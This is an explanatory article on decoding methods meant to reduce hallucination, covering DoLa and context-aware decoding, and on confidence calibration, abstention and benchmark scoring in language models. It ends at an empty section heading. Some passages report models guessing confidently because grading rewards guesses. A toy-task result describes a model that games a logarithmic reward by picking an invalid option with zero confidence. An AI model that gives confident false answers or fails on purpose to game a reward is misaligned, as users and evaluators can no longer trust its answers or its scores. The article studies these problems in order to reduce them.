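An ordinary temperature or top-p setting applies to a whole text, whereas researchers have designed decoding methods that treat each token differently. Some can also change which token ranks first. These decoding methods produced large gains on older models. On newer models, their clearest benefit is making the model follow a document that contradicts its training.

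### Why one setting suits a text badly

A sentence about Barack Obama's birth can start in many ways, but only one year is correct after "Barack Obama was born in". A sampling setting loose enough to vary the phrasing can also vary the year, and a setting strict enough to prevent that makes the phrasing dull or repetitive.

In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) measured the conflict between reducing factual errors and avoiding repetition. They had models continue short prompts, then calculated the share of names and dates in the output that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this error rate was 39.9% with greedy decoding and 52.4% with top-p at 0.9. But 33.1% of the greedy continuations ended in repetition, compared with 0.2% for top-p.

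The measure is rough, because a true name counts as an error if the article omits it. It correlated fairly well with one expert's fact-checking (−0.77) but less well with the majority view of three annotators (−0.46). The gap between greedy decoding and top-p is much larger than the temperature effects that Renze and Guven found on exams. A likely reason is that these older models were writing open-ended text, so there were many points in each text where sampling could pick a wrong name.

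### Factual-nucleus sampling

Lee and colleagues proposed lowering top-p as each sentence goes on. They reasoned that the opening of a sentence rarely commits the model to a fact. "Samuel Witwer's father is" cannot be false yet, but adding "a Lutheran minister" makes it false. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, sets top-p for token t of a sentence to

p_t = max(w, p × d^(t−1))

Here p is the starting value, d is the decay factor and w is the floor. Top-p returns to p after each full stop. With p = 0.9, d = 0.9 and w = 0.3, top-p is 0.90 at token 1 of a sentence, 0.59 at token 5 and 0.35 at token 10. At token 12 it would drop to 0.28, so the floor of 0.30 applies from there to the end of the sentence.

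Suppose models A and B are each writing a sentence that names Australia's capital, and top-p falls as the sentence goes on. Model A gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.80, so from token 3 onwards, when top-p is 0.73 or less, it can only write "Canberra". Model B gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.55, so from token 6 onwards, when top-p is no higher than that, it can only write "Sydney".

The method adds almost no computation. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, it came close to greedy decoding on errors with much less repetition:

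| Decoding | Name and date errors | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, floor 0.7 | 46.2% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, floor 0.3 | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |

Diversity here is the share of four-word sequences that are distinct across ten continuations of the same prompt. The reset at each full stop is important, because decay with no reset or floor gave 30.7% repetition, almost as bad as greedy decoding. Lee and colleagues also tried fixed top-p values from 0.3 to 0.9, which produced more errors than factual-nucleus sampling at the same level of diversity.

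Position in the sentence is only a rough guide to where the facts are, though. "In 1961, Barack Obama was born" puts the year near the start, where top-p is still high. The period in an abbreviation such as "Dr." could also reset top-p just before a name.

Lee and colleagues' best result was a fall in errors from 33.3% to 14.5% for a 530-billion-parameter model, but most of that fall came from training rather than decoding. They trained the model further on Wikipedia, with the article's title placed before each sentence, which reduced errors to 18.3% with ordinary top-p sampling. Factual-nucleus sampling reduced them by another 3.8 points.

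### Temperature that follows entropy

Entropy-based dynamic temperature sets T at each step according to how spread out the model's token probabilities are, rather than by position in the sentence. It usually sets a low temperature when one token dominates. In a very simple version, T equals the entropy, up to a maximum of 1. Model A's entropy is 0.613, and setting T to 0.613 cuts its error rate from 20% to 7.1%. Model B's entropy is 0.845, and setting T to 0.845 raises its error rate slightly, from 60% to 60.7%.

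Entropy can also be one part of a broader confidence score. *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2024) includes this option:

F = ½ × (p_max + 1/(ηH + 1)) − γ

Here p_max is the top token's probability, H is the entropy, η weights the entropy, and γ shifts the result. With η = 1 and γ = 0, model A scores 0.71 and model B scores 0.55.

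The calculation takes little compute, but a distribution can be spread out either because there are many good ways to phrase a thought or because the model lacks a fact, such as a date. A rule that keeps the temperature high in both cases allows a lot of randomness even where the model lacks the fact, but lowering it in both cases would make the phrasing stiff.

### DoLa: contrasting late and early layers

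A language model processes text in a series of layers (LLaMA-7B has 32). Normally only the last layer's output is converted into next-word probabilities, but software can apply the same conversion to an earlier layer to show what the model would have predicted at that point. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) did this in *DoLa* and found that predictions of words such as "was" and "the" tend to settle by the middle layers, while predictions of names and dates keep changing until near the end. In their example about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" is likely at every layer, and the right answer, "Olympia", gains probability only in the later ones.

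DoLa (short for "decoding by contrasting layers") favours tokens whose probability has grown. At each step, the software compares the last layer with a set of earlier layers and picks the one whose distribution differs most. It drops every token less than a tenth as likely as the top one, the same test as min-p at 0.1. Each remaining token gets the score

score = log(q_last / q_early)

and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Unlike temperature or truncation, this can change the ranking. Suppose an early layer of model B gives Sydney 0.60 and Canberra 0.10, and the last layer gives them 0.55 and 0.40. Melbourne, at 0.05, falls below the cut-off. Sydney's ratio is 0.92 and Canberra's is 4, so Canberra ends up with 81%.

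The same step can replace a right answer with a wrong one. If model A's early layer already gives Canberra 0.70 and Sydney 0.05, the ratios of last-layer to early-layer probability are 1.14 for Canberra and 3 for Sydney. Sydney then wins with 72%, although the model was fairly sure of Canberra. The cut-off prevents this only when the wrong answer is less than a tenth as likely as the right one. It also prevents DoLa from selecting a right answer that is much less likely than the wrong one, so methods like this remove few confident errors.

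Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four LLaMA models with TruthfulQA. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose by 12 to 17 percentage points. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 26.9% to 40.8%. Decoding took 1% to 8% longer. DoLa sometimes repeated earlier sentences, so the researchers added a repetition penalty.

Part of the gain came from answering more often. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative, and LLaMA-33B gave that reply to 38% of the questions under ordinary decoding and 8% under DoLa. Its share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, while its combined score rose from 31.7% to 49.1%. Truthfulness rose for the other three models.

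Later tests of DoLa gave mixed results. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) tested it on six models without instruction training, including Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. DoLa raised accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA by 1.6 to 9.3 points, but in that format the model only scores the answers it is given and doesn't write its own.

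*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct by having it write its own answers to 200 TruthfulQA questions. With greedy decoding, 61% of the answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 60% under the best of seven DoLa settings. A difference of two questions does not show that DoLa does harm, and Sun had to reimplement the method because the official code does not work with Llama 3. Still, a 12-point gain should have been visible. Instruction training may already provide much of the improvement that DoLa gave older models.

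Asking the model to reason step by step raised the score by 12 points on the same questions. Sun also asked it to criticize and revise its answers to all 817 questions. This raised the score by 3.1 points when a Llama model judged the answers but lowered it by 3.9 when GPT-6 Astra judged the same text, so small gains on this test may reflect the choice of judge.

Another possible problem is that the improvement comes from the cut-off rather than the contrast. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) examined related methods in models that describe images. When the models wrote freely, the improvement came from the cut-off, which moves sampling closer to greedy decoding, and the contrast contributed nothing. The cut-off can't explain the multiple-choice gains, which involve no sampling, but the finding is a good reason to compare any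 such method with plain greedy decoding.

### Context-aware decoding: with and without the document

Models sometimes answer from memory when the user has supplied a document that says something else. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed running the model twice at each step, once with the document and once without, and boosting the tokens that the document makes more likely:

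new logit = (1 + α) × logit with document − α × logit without document

At α = 0, this is ordinary decoding. Suppose a document says the 2024 Olympics were held in Cape Town. The model assigns probabilities of 0.55 to Paris and 0.45 to Cape Town with the document, and 0.95 and 0.05 without it. At α = 1, each token's new weight is its squared probability with the document divided by its probability without it. The weights are 0.32 for Paris and 4.05 for Cape Town, so Cape Town's probability rises to 93% after normalization.

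Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on questions paired with passages in which the answer had been replaced by another name. LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with context-aware decoding. The method also raised the model's score for keeping news summaries consistent with the article from 76.8 to 87.8. When the passages were unaltered, it lowered the score of FLAN-T5 11B, which had been trained on the original questions, by three points.

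That small loss turned out to be the method's main weakness. Suppose the document correctly gives Paris as the host and mentions Los Angeles as the next one. The model gives Paris 0.90 and Los Angeles 0.10 with the document, and 0.98 and 0.02 without it. At α = 1, Los Angeles rises to 0.38, because the document could hardly make Paris more likely and the contrast therefore favours Los Angeles.

Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, retested the method in November on six models: four Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched off, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Most of the scores measure word overlap with the expected answer:

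| Decoding | Passages that contradict training | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Lower temperature | 60.5 | 74.9 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | 67.4 | 75.5 |

Lowering the temperature had almost no effect, so sharper sampling does not explain the other gains. Context-aware decoding gained 7.8 points on contradictory passages, but on ordinary passages it gave wrong answers to 7.1% of the questions that ordinary sampling had answered correctly. When asked who plays Zooey in the film *I Love You, Man*, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "Rashida Jones" under ordinary sampling but gave the character's name, "Zooey Rice", under context-aware decoding.

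The last row of the table is Lee, Park and Lim's own method. Removing the passage from the prompt also removes the instruction to use it, so they contrast the full prompt with two altered ones. One tells the model to ignore the passage, and the other keeps the instruction but swaps in an unrelated passage. The instruction contrast has a strength of 1.0 and the passage contrast 0.5. The method turned 3.7% of the right answers on ordinary passages into wrong ones, about half as many as context-aware decoding, but generation took 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling.

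*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) describes a method that decides how to use the document for each token. If the model's next-token distributions with and without the document are similar, and the model is confident without it, the method ignores the document for that token. Otherwise, it uses the distribution with the document if one token is clearly the most likely, and contrasts the two distributions if not. Only 1% to 2% of tokens needed the contrast, and removing that step barely changed the results, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from choosing which distribution to use.

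That decision is still difficult when a document is misleading. On 100 hard questions paired with passages that mentioned a plausible wrong answer, Llama 3.1 8B got 50% right without the passage and 29% with it. Tao and Agrawal's method got 31%.

### Token-Guard: checking text during generation

Token-Guard checks candidate text at three levels before the model commits to it. Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, start with single tokens. The software compares the network's list of numbers for a candidate with the average for the tokens accepted so far:

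token score = 0.6 × similarity + 0.4 × probability

The software discards candidate tokens that score below 0.4. It groups the accepted tokens into segments and scores each segment on its tokens, how smoothly it reads and how well it fits the prompt. It keeps segments that score 0.75 or more and discards those below 0.55. For segments in between, the model rewrites the weakest token and its neighbours up to three times. The software then joins segments into whole answers and scores these for factual and logical consistency. If no answer reaches 0.7 after two rounds, it outputs "cannot answer".

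The first two levels measure confidence and fit, and a false answer can have both. If Sydney and Canberra both have a similarity of 0.9, model B's Sydney scores 0.76 and its Canberra 0.70, so both pass and Sydney still leads. Only the last level uses a comparison with knowledge sources, which affects how much each segment counts.

Zhu and colleagues tested Token-Guard on seven sets of questions about supplied texts. The average F1 score (word overlap with a reference answer) rose from 28.3 to 51.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 44.3 to 54.0 for Qwen3-8B. Step-by-step reasoning scored 34.6 with Llama and 45.1 with Qwen. Self-RAG, a method that retrieves evidence and criticizes its own drafts, scored slightly higher than Token-Guard with Llama, at 51.8.

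F1 can count a correct answer as an error, so it doesn't measure the hallucination rate. For example, Token-Guard correctly answered "Indogrammodes" to a question asking for a genus of moth found in India, but this counted as an error because the reference answer gives the family, Crambidae. Some of the gain also came from a prompt that tells the model to rely on the supplied text and use a fixed answer format. The average on two of the question sets was 56.2 with this prompt and 43.9 without it.

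Zhu and colleagues also varied the two temperatures in their software, one for the softmax step and one for sampling. These are the F1 scores:

| Softmax / sampling temperature | HaluEval | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 / 0.25 | 75.6 | 41.9 |
| 0.30 / 0.40 | 79.6 | 43.6 |
| 0.50 / 0.60 | 73.3 | 43.3 |
| 0.80 / 0.80 | 67.1 | 42.3 |

The lowest temperature did not give the best result on either dataset. On RAGTruth, results at the four temperatures differed by less than two points, so temperature hardly mattered there.

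With checking, an average question took 113 seconds and 12,113 tokens, compared with about 10 seconds and 777 tokens for step-by-step reasoning. Questions about COVID-19 research took five minutes each. With the same time and tokens, a developer could have the model answer the question about a dozen times and compare the results.

### Who can use these methods

Most of these methods need access that commercial services don't give:

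| Method | What it needs | Extra cost | Can it change the top token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual-nucleus sampling | Control of top-p at every token | Almost none | No |
| Entropy-based temperature | All token probabilities | Almost none | No |
| DoLa | Output of the inner layers | 1–8% more time | Yes |
| Context-aware decoding | All token probabilities, for two prompts | About twice the computation | Yes |
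| Token-Guard | The network's internal numbers for each token | About 12 times as long as step-by-step reasoning | Yes |

Anyone running an open-weight model can use all five methods. Customers of a hosted model usually can't use any of them, though the company that runs the model could build them in. Tao and Agrawal included GPT-5.2 in their study but could not run their method on it because OpenAI did not expose the logits. Even a service that returns the 20 most likely tokens would be awkward to use, since the developer would have to choose each token and send a new request for the next.

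The same restriction limits which models researchers can use. The newest models in these tests are small open ones such as Qwen3, so nobody outside the companies knows how much the methods would help GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

Customers of hosted models can still change the prompt. Lee, Park and Lim told their six models to follow the passage even if it contradicted what they had learned in training. With ordinary sampling, this raised the score on passages with swapped answers from 56.9 to 60.3 and required no extra computation. That is a little under half of the 8-point gain from their decoding method. Using both raised the score to 66.8. A developer with an open model could reasonably start with the instruction and add contrastive decoding only if the model's answers still don't follow the documents.

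## Calibrated confidence and declining to answer

A model can decline the questions it would get wrong only if it is less confident about them than about the others. Pretraining tends to make a model's confidence match its accuracy, but the later training that turns it into a chatbot often makes this match worse. Five small open models gave at least ten times as many confident wrong answers after this later training.

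### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A single answer can't show this. Researchers therefore sort many answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

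ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Confidence range | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 55% | 11 (55%) | 0 points | 0 |
| 70–80% | 40 | 75% | 26 (65%) | 10 points | 4 |
| 90–100% | 40 | 95% | 30 (75%) | 20 points | 8 |

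The ECE is 12 percentage points, usually written as 0.12.

A low ECE doesn't mean that confidence helps to find errors. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence has an ECE of 0, but its confidence can't separate good answers from bad ones. Confidence can also separate them well when the ECE is very poor. Suppose a model using greedy decoding gives the right answer with 80% confidence on 70 of 100 questions, and a wrong answer with 55% confidence on the other 30. Its ECE is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 55 = 30.5 points, but if it declined to answer whenever its confidence was below 70%, it would make no errors.

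### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence with the same formula as sampling temperature, but it changes only the reported confidence, not the answer. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that networks had become worse calibrated even as they made fewer errors. Temperature scaling was the simplest correction they tried and often the most effective.

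The developer chooses the T that gives the correct labels the highest likelihood on held-out data, which are labelled examples not used in training. Suppose a model choosing between two options is always 95% confident but is right on only 75% of the held-out examples. The likelihood is highest when its confidence is 75%. A confidence of 95% corresponds to a logit gap of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and 75% to a gap of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, so T should be 2.94/1.10, or about 2.7.

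*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out that temperature scaling doesn't affect accuracy, because the top answer stays the same. It also can't correct confidence that is too low on some questions and too high on others. In the mix of 70 and 30 questions above, any T that raises the 80% confidence towards 100% also raises the 55% confidence on the wrong answers.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

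The two common ways to get a confidence figure from a language model are to compute it from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer and to ask the model to state a number.

Token probabilities measure how likely a particular wording is. If a model splits its probability equally between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", each gets at most 50%, even if no other city gets any probability. Longer answers also get lower probabilities, because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n), but this can make an answer look more certain than it is. Four tokens at 95% each have a geometric mean of 95%, but the probability of the whole answer is 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

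A confidence score that a model states in its answer is about the claim rather than the wording, and users can get one even from services that hide token probabilities. The standard prompt for HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions, asks for a confidence score with every answer, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. But the decoding step picks "90" as it picks any other token, so the score can change from one sample to the next. The model may also have had no training that ties the score to accuracy.

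Pretraining ties token probabilities to accuracy, at least roughly. It penalizes the model by −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the real text. If the model systematically gives too much probability to some kind of statement, lowering that probability would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the mismatch. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes this argument and reprints a chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards good answers.

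### Post-training and confident errors

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured the effect of post-training, which is all the training after pretraining. They compared five base models, which had only been pretrained, with the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and each answered 22,267 factual questions with greedy decoding. Trivia enthusiasts wrote some of the questions, and others were generated from a database that includes many obscure subjects. To measure confidence, the researchers used the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

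| Model | Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence: base | Post-trained | Increase | ECE: base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1× | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4× | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7× | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0× | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8× | 0.066 | 0.371 |

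When the base version of Mistral 7B was at least 95% confident, it was right 96% of the time. The post-trained version reached that confidence more than twice as often and was right only 75% of the time. In one case, it named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* with 99% confidence. Two annotators checked 500 confident errors from the five post-trained models and confirmed that 98.6% were factual errors.

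The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. A separate breakdown in the same paper lists 92 confident errors for Qwen3-8B before post-training and 924 after, a tenfold increase rather than a 35-fold one. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about whether post-training made the models more or less accurate.

Some of the increase comes from the chat format, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Huang and colleagues removed the format and still found 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as in the base models. They conclude that changes to the network account for most of the increase, but their counts support this for only one of the three models they tested, Mistral 7B. Removing the format eliminated about half of the extra errors for that model, two-thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B.

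They also followed one model, Tülu 3, through its published training stages. The base model made 63 confident errors. After training on example conversations, it made 258, and after training on pairs of better and worse answers, it made 621. After the last stage, reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify, it made 852.

### Why resampling and prompts remove few of them

Most of these are consistent errors, so changing the temperature does little to fix them. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 confident errors from two models and sampled ten new answers to each question:

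| Temperature | Mistral 7B: same wrong answer | Mistral 7B: right answer | Qwen3-8B: same wrong answer | Qwen3-8B: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 1.2% | 96.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 3.8% | 86.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 7.1% | 72.3% | 5.9% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 12.4% | 49.5% | 10.8% |

Raising the temperature mostly replaced one wrong answer with another. In Mistral 7B, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 42 on the questions about obscure subjects, so sampling settings loose enough to include it would also allow dozens of wrong tokens. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among repeated answers, had an AUROC of 0.51 on the post-trained models, hardly better than guessing.

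The researchers also tried five remedies that don't require retraining: prompting the model to admit uncertainty, asking it to review its answer in a second turn, taking a majority vote over several samples, using DoLa, and applying a cut-off based on entropy. When required to keep at least 97% of the confident correct answers, none of the remedies removed more than about 8% of the confident errors.

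That ceiling depends on the 97% requirement. On Qwen3-8B, the prompt removed 74.8% of the confident errors but kept only 65.2% of the right answers. If those rates held for all of the model's confident answers, the prompt would remove about 1,320 errors and lose about 1,790 right answers. This is a bad trade if an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, but a good one if an error does three times that much harm. Some results were bad by any standard. When a version of Tülu 3 reviewed its own answers, it abandoned nearly all the errors but kept just 1.9% of the right answers.

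A stricter confidence threshold helped only slightly. Among answers already above 95% confidence, discarding the least confident fifth raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% and Qwen3-8B's from 73.8% to 79.3%.

### Limiting confidence during training

Huang and colleagues trace part of the problem to direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For each pair, DPO minimizes

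loss = −ln σ(β × m)

Here m is how much more the model now favours the better answer than it did at the start, β is a fixed weight, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The loss keeps falling as m grows, so training always pushes m higher, even on a fact the model never learned.

Their fix caps β × m, and a pair that exceeds the cap no longer affects training. In the main version the cap is 3.8 × exp(−H/ln V), where H is the starting model's entropy and V is its vocabulary size. The cap is 3.8 when the starting model gives all its probability to a single token and about 1.4 when it gives every token equal probability.

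The cap mainly stops long training from adding confident errors. Mistral 7B began with 1,615 confident errors. After one pass through the training data, it made 1,630 with standard DPO and 1,591 with the cap, a difference of 2.4%. After eight passes, it made 2,409 and 1,559, which is the 35.3% reduction the researchers emphasize. The capped model was still badly calibrated at that point, with an ECE of 0.332.

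The study covers only short answers from small models without search. Qwen3-14B made more confident errors than Qwen3-8B, so the study gives no sign that larger models make fewer of them within this size range. The results can't show how often GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 is confidently wrong.

### How grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that models guess because tests reward guessing. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although it was told to answer only if it knew.

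Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 30, while the other guesses and gets 6 right. The guesser scores 76 and the abstainer 70, although the guesser gives 24 false answers. In one review of ten popular benchmarks, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but under its scoring guide an abstention might still score below a fair answer with invented details.

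They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold, t, and charging t/(1 − t) points for an error. A right answer still earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0. A model with confidence c then expects

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

from answering. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives c(1 − t) − (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c − t. Answering therefore pays only when c is greater than t.

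| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score at 80% confidence | Expected score at 55% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 | −0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.00 | −3.50 |

At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points per error, so the guesser loses 72 points for its 24 errors and its score drops to 4. The model that abstains still scores 70. (The paper's text gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

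Some school exams have long used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated in each question's instructions, because the penalty determines how cautious a model should be. They also want it added to the established benchmarks, because they think a separate hallucination test would have little influence while the best-known leaderboards continued to reward guessing.

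### Objections to the proposal

The scoring rule works only if the model's confidence is reliable. At t = 0.5, model B would answer "Sydney" with 55% confidence and lose a point. At t = 0.9, the post-trained Mistral 7B would answer every question on which it was at least 95% confident. A quarter of those answers are wrong, so it would lose an average of about 1.5 points per question. Defenders can reply that the low score would reveal the poor calibration and give developers a reason to fix it. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing models at several thresholds to see whether they become more cautious as the penalty rises.

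It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from grading. The argument shows that an incentive exists, but the paper includes no experiment in which different grading reduced hallucination. Huang and colleagues' results only partly support the argument. Confident errors in Tülu 3 rose by 37% during the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers, but most of the overall increase came earlier, when the model was learning from conversations and preferences.

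Search and step-by-step reasoning could reduce a model's need to guess. Reasoning does help with some errors. DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. But the researchers argue that search sometimes finds nothing, and ordinary grading still rewards a guess in those cases.

A program with a list of known answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate, though it would be much less useful. Some nevertheless believe that hallucination is unavoidable under any grading rule. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves something close to this, but only for calibrated base models. The 2025 paper extends the proof, with the same limit, by using the model as a classifier that judges whether statements are true. The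 model's rate of generating errors must be at least about twice its error rate as a classifier on an even mix of true and false statements. If it misjudges 20% of such a mix of statements about birthdays, at least about 40% of the birthdays it generates should be wrong.

Sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. A biography can contain 20 true claims and one false one, and "some time in autumn" may be a better reply than an exact date or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues accept this but argue that three categories are still better than two.

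### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also put calibration into the training reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence, q, between 0 and 1 along with its answer. The reward is

R = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is called the Brier score. A right answer at 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one at 80% loses 0.64.

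Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states its confidence as q. The expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q², which is highest when q = p, so the model does best by stating the actual probability that its answer is right. When it does, the expected reward is p², so the model also gets a higher reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence, but it can grow without limit. Under it, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right earns about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. A model therefore earns more by failing on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier score removes this incentive because it never exceeds 1.

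Damani and colleagues confirmed this on a toy task in which the model had to predict the next option from a list. With the logarithmic penalty, it learned to choose an invalid option and state zero confidence almost every time. Its ECE was 0, the best possible score, but its accuracy was also 0. With the Brier score, accuracy was 34.4% and ECE was 0.02. The toy task is good evidence for choosing the Brier score, but it doesn't show how well the method works on factual questions. The reward trains only the stated confidence, so the token probabilities that Huang and colleagues measured could remain overconfident.

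### Removing uncertain claims from long answers

If a model is unsure of one date in a biography, conformal filtering can remove that date and keep the rest, so the model doesn't have to decline the whole request. The method removes claims whose confidence falls below a threshold, chosen to keep the share of filtered answers that still contain a false claim at or below a target, α.

The developer collects n test answers, splits them into claims, gives each claim a confidence score and checks whether the claim is true. For each answer, the developer notes the highest score of any false claim, or 0 if there are none. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these numbers, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. In each new answer, the software then deletes every claim that scores at or below the threshold.

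Suppose the highest false scores in nine test answers are 0, 0.20, 0.31, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.60, 0.72 and 0.91, and α is 20%. Then k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.72. If a new answer has claims scoring 0.95, 0.80 and 0.55, the software keeps the first two. The method works because a new answer's highest false score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has at least an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth of the nine test scores.

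This guarantee holds whether or not the scores are calibrated, but only if the new questions are like the test questions. It is also an average, so the error rate can be much higher on a particular subject. Confident errors raise the threshold, which can cause the software to delete true claims as well. If two of the nine test answers had contained a false claim scoring 0.97, the threshold would have been 0.97, and the software would have deleted all three claims in the new answer.

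### How often current models decline

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers. The original version gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). This matches Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The models answer without tools such as web search.

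On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67 out of 100, and the highest accuracy, 79%. But Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%, followed by a small model, LFM3-1.7B, at 8%.

The "hallucination rate" here is not the share of answers that are wrong. It is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

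so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. Two invented models show the difference:

| On 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of given answers that are wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable model | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 13% | 68 |
| Cautious model | 10 | 5 | 85 | 6% | 33% | 5 |

The cautious model has a far lower hallucination rate, but users have more reason to doubt the answers it gives. Claude Fable 5.2 resembles the knowledgeable model. The gap between its accuracy and its net score implies that it got about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, although only about 13% of the answers it gave were wrong. At the other extreme, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page lists a rate of 1% for a small model, MiniCPM5-1B, on the earlier version of the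 test. That model declined or only partly answered 99% of the questions it didn't get right.

Scores have risen quickly. When Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience*, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. GPT-6 Astra later scored 44 on the same version. The current version omits questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the older ones.

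Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its overall Intelligence Index, where accuracy counts for 10% and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 1, for 5%. This gives models some credit for abstaining, but it can also lower a model's score when it answers more questions correctly. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it now declines. Its accuracy would rise to 80%, adding 0.10 points to the index. But its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, or from 57% to 60%, subtracting 0.14 points. Its overall score would therefore fall slightly, even though it made no new errors.

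## Detecting invented answers by asking repeatedly

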